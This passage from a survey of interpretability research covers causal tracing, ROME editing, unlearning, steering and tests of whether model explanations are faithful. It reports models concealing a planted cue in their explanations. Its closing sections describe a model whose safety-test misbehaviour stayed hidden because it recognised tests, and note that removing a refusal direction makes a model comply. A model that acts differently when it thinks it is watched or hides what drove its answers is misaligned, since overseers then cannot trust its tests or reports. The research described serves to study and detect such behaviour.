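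They measured how similar the features were in the two runs. Then they removed the features that both runs shared from the direct run, and recorded the effect on the answer:

causal effect = probability of the answer − probability after removing the shared features

Overlap in concepts is a poor substitute for the intervention when testing whether the reasoning reflected what drove the answer, because questions with more overlap did not reliably show a larger causal effect. The rank correlation between overlap and effect was mostly between 0.0 and 0.2, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of overlap. By the best of the three measures, questions with above-median overlap were only 8% more likely than questions overall to have an above-median effect.

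Wang and colleagues compared removing the shared features with removing randomly chosen features that weren't shared. The random removals had much smaller effects in most cases, but there were often too few unshared features for a fair comparison. In Llama-3.1-8B on one set of logic questions, an average of 13.4 of the 17.6 active features were shared, which left about four for the control. Qwen3-8B had enough unshared features on a set of mathematics problems, where removing the shared features lowered the probability of the answer by 0.17, compared with 0.10 for random features and 0.07 for a control matched for the size of the change.

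Removing the most active features, shared or not, generally had a slightly larger effect than removing the same number of shared features. The shared features may therefore matter mainly because they are highly active. Even a large effect shows only that both runs end in a similar state that supports the answer. The written steps could have played no part in producing that state.

In one of the paper's examples of unfaithful reasoning, Gemma-2 2B had to choose a characteristic that people aren't born with. It correctly wrote that people learn skills and that genetics determines height, but then answered "height". Although the reasoning contradicts the answer, the causal effect was 0.16, only moderately below the average of 0.28 for that model and set of questions.

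The researchers also report that some concepts with a large causal effect never appear in the written reasoning. This evidence comes from case studies, and the concepts are named from texts that activate each feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed that such descriptions often miss what a feature does to the output. A concept that seems to be missing from the reasoning may therefore have the wrong name.

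### Controls that leave out only the tested variable

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, sets a stricter standard for such claims. The experiments concern explanations that models give after answering multiple-choice questions. Each question begins with a sentence stating that a domain expert chose a particular option, which is always wrong. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Their explanations mentioned the expert in only 0.4%, 1.8% and 6.4% of cases.

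When the explanation omits the cue, the model may have made up a reason without using any information about the cue, or it may have used that information without mentioning it. To tell these apart, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in activation space that represents which option the expert named, changed the activation along that direction, and measured how far the start of the explanation shifted towards what the model would have written under a different cue.

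Any sufficiently large change can shift the output somewhat, so the effect needs a control. The paper requires one that resembles the real intervention as closely as possible but contains no information about the cue:

specific effect = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

Suppose the real direction moves the explanation 10% of the way towards the other cue, and a control direction moves it 7%. The specific effect is the difference, 3%. The control reproduces 70% of the real direction's effect, and the result fails because the paper requires that share to be reliably below 50%.

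The choice of control made a large difference in Llama-3.2-3B. The learned direction predicted the cue almost perfectly, and changing it had a larger effect than changing a random direction with the same statistical properties as the activations. But when Eftekharizadeh repeated the whole learning procedure with scrambled cue labels, the resulting direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. Most of the apparent evidence therefore came from how the procedure finds directions.

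A patching experiment gave a similar result. Copying activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that explained it shifted the explanation by 0.194, compared with 0.189 when the activations came from a run with a different cue. Almost none of the effect, then, depended on which option the expert had named.

A model that fails the control may still use the cue through an untested route, so Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiments haven't established that it does. Passing isn't conclusive either. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard on one measure, but the real and control interventions changed its activations by different amounts. Changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model was explaining, so the model may have responded to the disagreement instead of to the option.

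The same standard could improve the test of written reasoning. A suitable control would remove features that a direct answer shares with the reasoning about an unrelated question. This would show how much of the effect comes from features common to all multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues ran a related check that left out features shared on more than 90% of questions. On average, 87% of the causal effect remained, but only 30% remained for Llama-3.1-8B on the logic questions.

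## Whether causal findings help to edit, steer or predict a model

Researchers can test a causal finding by checking whether it lets them do or predict something new. This test is more independent than most of the checks described so far, which compare one measurement inside a network with another. For example, if researchers know where a model stores a fact, they might be able to change it there.

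### Finding a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried this with GPT-2 XL. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with noise as the corruption. While the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", restore one activation from a run without noise, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

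Averaged across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention heads later copy the facts to the end of the sentence.

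They tested this by rewriting facts in the weights of one such MLP. Their editing method, ROME, treats the MLP's second weight matrix as a memory. The memory turns a key (the pattern of neuron activity for a subject) into a value (a vector that carries the subject's properties). To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME uses gradient descent to find a value that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix so that the Space Needle's key produces this value. In simplified form:

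new matrix = old matrix + (new value − old value) × keyᵀ / (keyᵀ × key)

Suppose the matrix is the single row (2, 7) and the key is (1, 0), so the old value is 2. To change the value to 5, ROME changes the matrix to (5, 7). Another subject, with the key (0, 1), still gets the value 7. The full formula also takes into account which patterns of neuron activity are common in ordinary text.

On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Meng and colleagues took their editing results as confirmation that middle-layer MLPs store facts.

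### Whether the located layer is the best one to edit

If a model stores a fact in a particular layer, an edit there should work better than an edit elsewhere. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this for 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Causal tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor edit. The researchers used ROME on each fact at several layers and scored each edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

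rewrite score = (new answer's probability after the edit − its probability before) / (1 − its probability before)

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Across all edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

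The average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of that 94.7% probably reflects failed edits to the last layer. Since almost all other edits succeeded, there was also little variation left for tracing to explain. But this can't be the whole reason for the weak result. Hase and colleagues also used four editing methods to erase facts, strengthen them and make other kinds of edit. Success varied more in these experiments, and the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 percentage points.

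The link was strongest when the edit made the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a setup that closely copies the tracing experiment. Even then, editing the same early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than choosing each fact's layer from the tracing results.

Causal tracing may have found the wrong place. Zhang and Nanda's results give this some support, because the peak in the middle layers almost disappeared when they replaced the subject instead of adding noise. Hase and colleagues prefer another explanation, that where a model carries a fact and where best to change it are different questions. Layers add to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what another contributes. Suppose layer 15 adds 4 to the logit of "Seattle", and an edit makes layer 6 add 10 to the logit of "Paris". The edit changes the answer even though layer 15 still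 adds 4 to "Seattle".

The editing results don't distinguish between these explanations, because an override could work whether or not tracing had found the right layer. ROME's success is therefore weak evidence for the original localisation, and Makelov and colleagues concluded the same about such edits.

### Removing a fact so that it stays removed

An override leaves the original fact in the model, and a differently worded question or some retraining might bring it back. So knowing where the fact comes from could matter more for removing it than for changing one answer.

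In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found evidence for this in three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They divide factual recall into a lookup stage, in which MLPs add information such as an athlete's sport, and an extraction stage, in which later components turn that information into an answer. Causal tracing scores components by their effect on the answer, so they expected it to score extraction components higher. They retrained different sets of components, each with the same number of weights, to make the models name the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes.

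When the researchers asked about the athletes in multiple-choice form, models with edited lookup MLPs gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models whose edited components were chosen in other ways. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts returned in models edited using causal tracing, compared with about 20% in models with edited lookup MLPs.

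The advantage depended on the task. All the methods did about equally well when the researchers changed every athlete in one sport, and on a broader set of facts retraining brought back almost nothing for any method. The sports result is also not a clear success for causal tests, because Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers by looking for the point where a probe's accuracy at reading the sport rose sharply. For the broader facts they did intervene, measuring each MLP's effect on the answer through the extraction components. Edits to the MLPs with the largest effects again carried over best to multiple-choice questions.

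In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose which weights would store the information, so they did not have to infer its location. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented people's personal details. They assigned each group of people a random 5% of the eligible weights, and only those weights could change when the model trained on that group's details. They then ran several methods for removing information and measured the chance that a random weight from the assigned set showed more signs of editing than a random weight from outside it. Guessing would give 0.5.

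For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a method that was given the right weights scored 0.915, yet the two suppressed the addresses almost equally well. But when the researchers retrained the models on other people's details and prompted them for the removed ones, the models edited using the right weights leaked the fewest addresses. For phone and driving licence numbers, the best existing method resisted this attack equally well.

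These results show that knowing the correct location can help, but they don't show that current causal tests can find it. One of the methods Boglioni and colleagues tested chooses its layers from earlier causal tracing results, and it removed the least. The planted storage is also artificial, because weights scattered at random don't form a component that a researcher could find by patching. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) studies how to remove a person's identity from models that process both images and text. It combines causal tracing with experiments that transplant weights, to separate the layers involved in recall from those where an edit can remove the information.

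### Steering success as a score

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, proposed judging interpretability methods directly by how well they control a model's output. If a feature represents "yoga", strengthening it should make the model write about yoga, and the text should still make sense. They tested this on four language models with 210 open-ended prompts and ten simple topics. They measured success as the share of texts that mentioned the topic. Another language model rated coherence, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94.

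The logit lens and the tuned lens did best overall, with success rates of about 0.5 and 0.6 while the text stayed close to its normal coherence. The logit lens applies the model's final conversion into logits to an earlier layer, and the tuned lens applies a learned correction first. Sparse autoencoders, probes and ordinary steering vectors did worse. In the three models that can follow such a prompt, every method did worse than prompting the model to write about the topic.

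The probes had detected every topic with 100% accuracy, which again shows that accurate detection does not guarantee control. Sparse autoencoder features often had inaccurate labels. For example, a feature labelled "references to coffee" might respond to beans instead. The test also favoured the lenses, because it counted mentions of a word and a lens edit directly promotes that word. Their lead may therefore not extend to concepts that have no single word.

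A score based on control measures only how well a method changes the output, so prompting can score highest without explaining anything about the network. Bhalla and colleagues also found that the lenses and the sparse autoencoders changed activations in almost perpendicular directions, even when both succeeded. Since either direction can make the model mention yoga, success doesn't show which one, if any, the model uses when it mentions yoga without intervention.

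### Control from randomly chosen places

Wang and Veitch (2025) show in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that evidence from editing can look strong even when the localisation is wrong. Following earlier work, they used probes to select the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple steering vector at these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

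This result is weaker evidence than it appears that the selected heads represent truthfulness, because the method took its steering vectors from the same activations as the probes, so heads with poor probes also got poor vectors. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Trained edits at the selected heads worked about as well as training across the whole model, but edits at random heads often worked just as well. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were as effective as training the whole model, and none of the five had a good probe.

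Later layers respond to a signal in the residual stream wherever it comes from. So a trained edit can use almost any head to write a useful signal, even a head that plays no part in truthful answers on ordinary inputs. A successful edit shows that the head can influence whether answers are truthful, but not that it normally does.

*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter protocol that also measures whether an intervention affects unrelated behaviour and whether it works on new inputs. It distinguishes reusing a complete intervention from keeping only its locations and refitting its strengths. Reusing the complete intervention is the harder test of a localisation, because refitting can compensate for a badly chosen location.

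### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

Predicting what a model does when nobody intervenes tests its natural mechanism more directly. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used causal findings to predict when a model will answer wrongly. In one of their five tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two others. They used DAS on ordinary prompts to locate the variables of a proposed algorithm. When they then changed details that shouldn't matter, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, the model made more mistakes.

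To predict whether an answer is right, the researchers take the located variable's value from the new prompt and patch it into several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. If the patched runs give the same answer as the original run on the new prompt, the variable was enough to determine that answer, so they predict it is correct. If the answers differ, the original answer probably depended on something outside the proposed algorithm.

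Suppose the model answers "yes" to a question about prices in lira. Patching the variable into ten familiar prompts might produce "yes" nine times, which suggests the model's original answer is correct, or only three times, which suggests it is wrong. The actual score uses the probability of the answer instead of a count.

Huang and colleagues' method for predicting whether a model's answer is correct did about as well as the model's own confidence, or slightly better, on familiar kinds of prompt. On changed prompts it did considerably better than earlier methods. They report that it raised the chance of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one by an average of 13.84%.

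This is better evidence for the located variables than successful steering is, because the mistakes happen in ordinary runs and on kinds of prompt the researchers hadn't used to find the variables. But the method predicts only whether an answer is right, not which wrong answer the model will give. A clear signal for an answer may also correlate with correctness even if the proposed algorithm is wrong. Testing several rival algorithms on the same prompts would show how much the prediction depends on having the right one.

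### Practical tasks or full understanding

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should measure progress by objective tasks on current models, chosen because success would bring them closer to a real safety goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to make them reproduce activations more accurately. It found improvements in accuracy hard to interpret, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built on these features to work better on new kinds of data, but they mostly didn't.

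The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by its developer, Anthropic. The model's rate of misbehaviour in safety tests had dropped to 0%, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When the auditors subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders didn't improve on it. The intervention made a misleading test more informative, even though the auditors understood very little of the mechanism.

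Practical tasks can test understanding. If a model refuses harmful requests because of one direction in its activations, removing that direction should make it comply. *ObserverBench* (2026) similarly evaluates estimates of what happens inside a model by whether they lead to better choices of intervention. The DeepMind team warns that researchers can do well on a task without solving the underlying problem. A lie detector that only flags a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly and still miss strategic deception.

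In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, first author on the weight-sparse transformer study, argues that researchers should keep pursuing a full understanding of neural networks. Gao compares practical methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. Someone who doesn't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working. This matters for safety because future models may be very different from those researchers test their methods on. Gao also argues that the ambitious approach does provide feedback, because researchers can measure whether circuits pass increasingly strict tests such as causal scrubbing. However, Gao says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests so far.

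One commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer make even approximate explanations unreliable. The commenter accepted that the ambitious approach is more likely to carry over to very different systems. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that when interpretability must compete with simpler methods on practical tasks, the work that survives is whatever improves the score, whether or not it adds to understanding. Joshi and colleagues see causal theory as a complement to practical tasks, because it can specify when success on a task should extend to new conditions.

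The Sonnet 4.5 audit also illustrates Gao's concern. According to the DeepMind post, many steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without bringing out the misbehaviour. A vector that did bring it out might have removed the model's awareness of the test or made the model behave worse for another reason. Either could explain the rise from 0% to 8%. If the vector only removes that awareness, it should hardly change the model's behaviour in situations it already treats as real.
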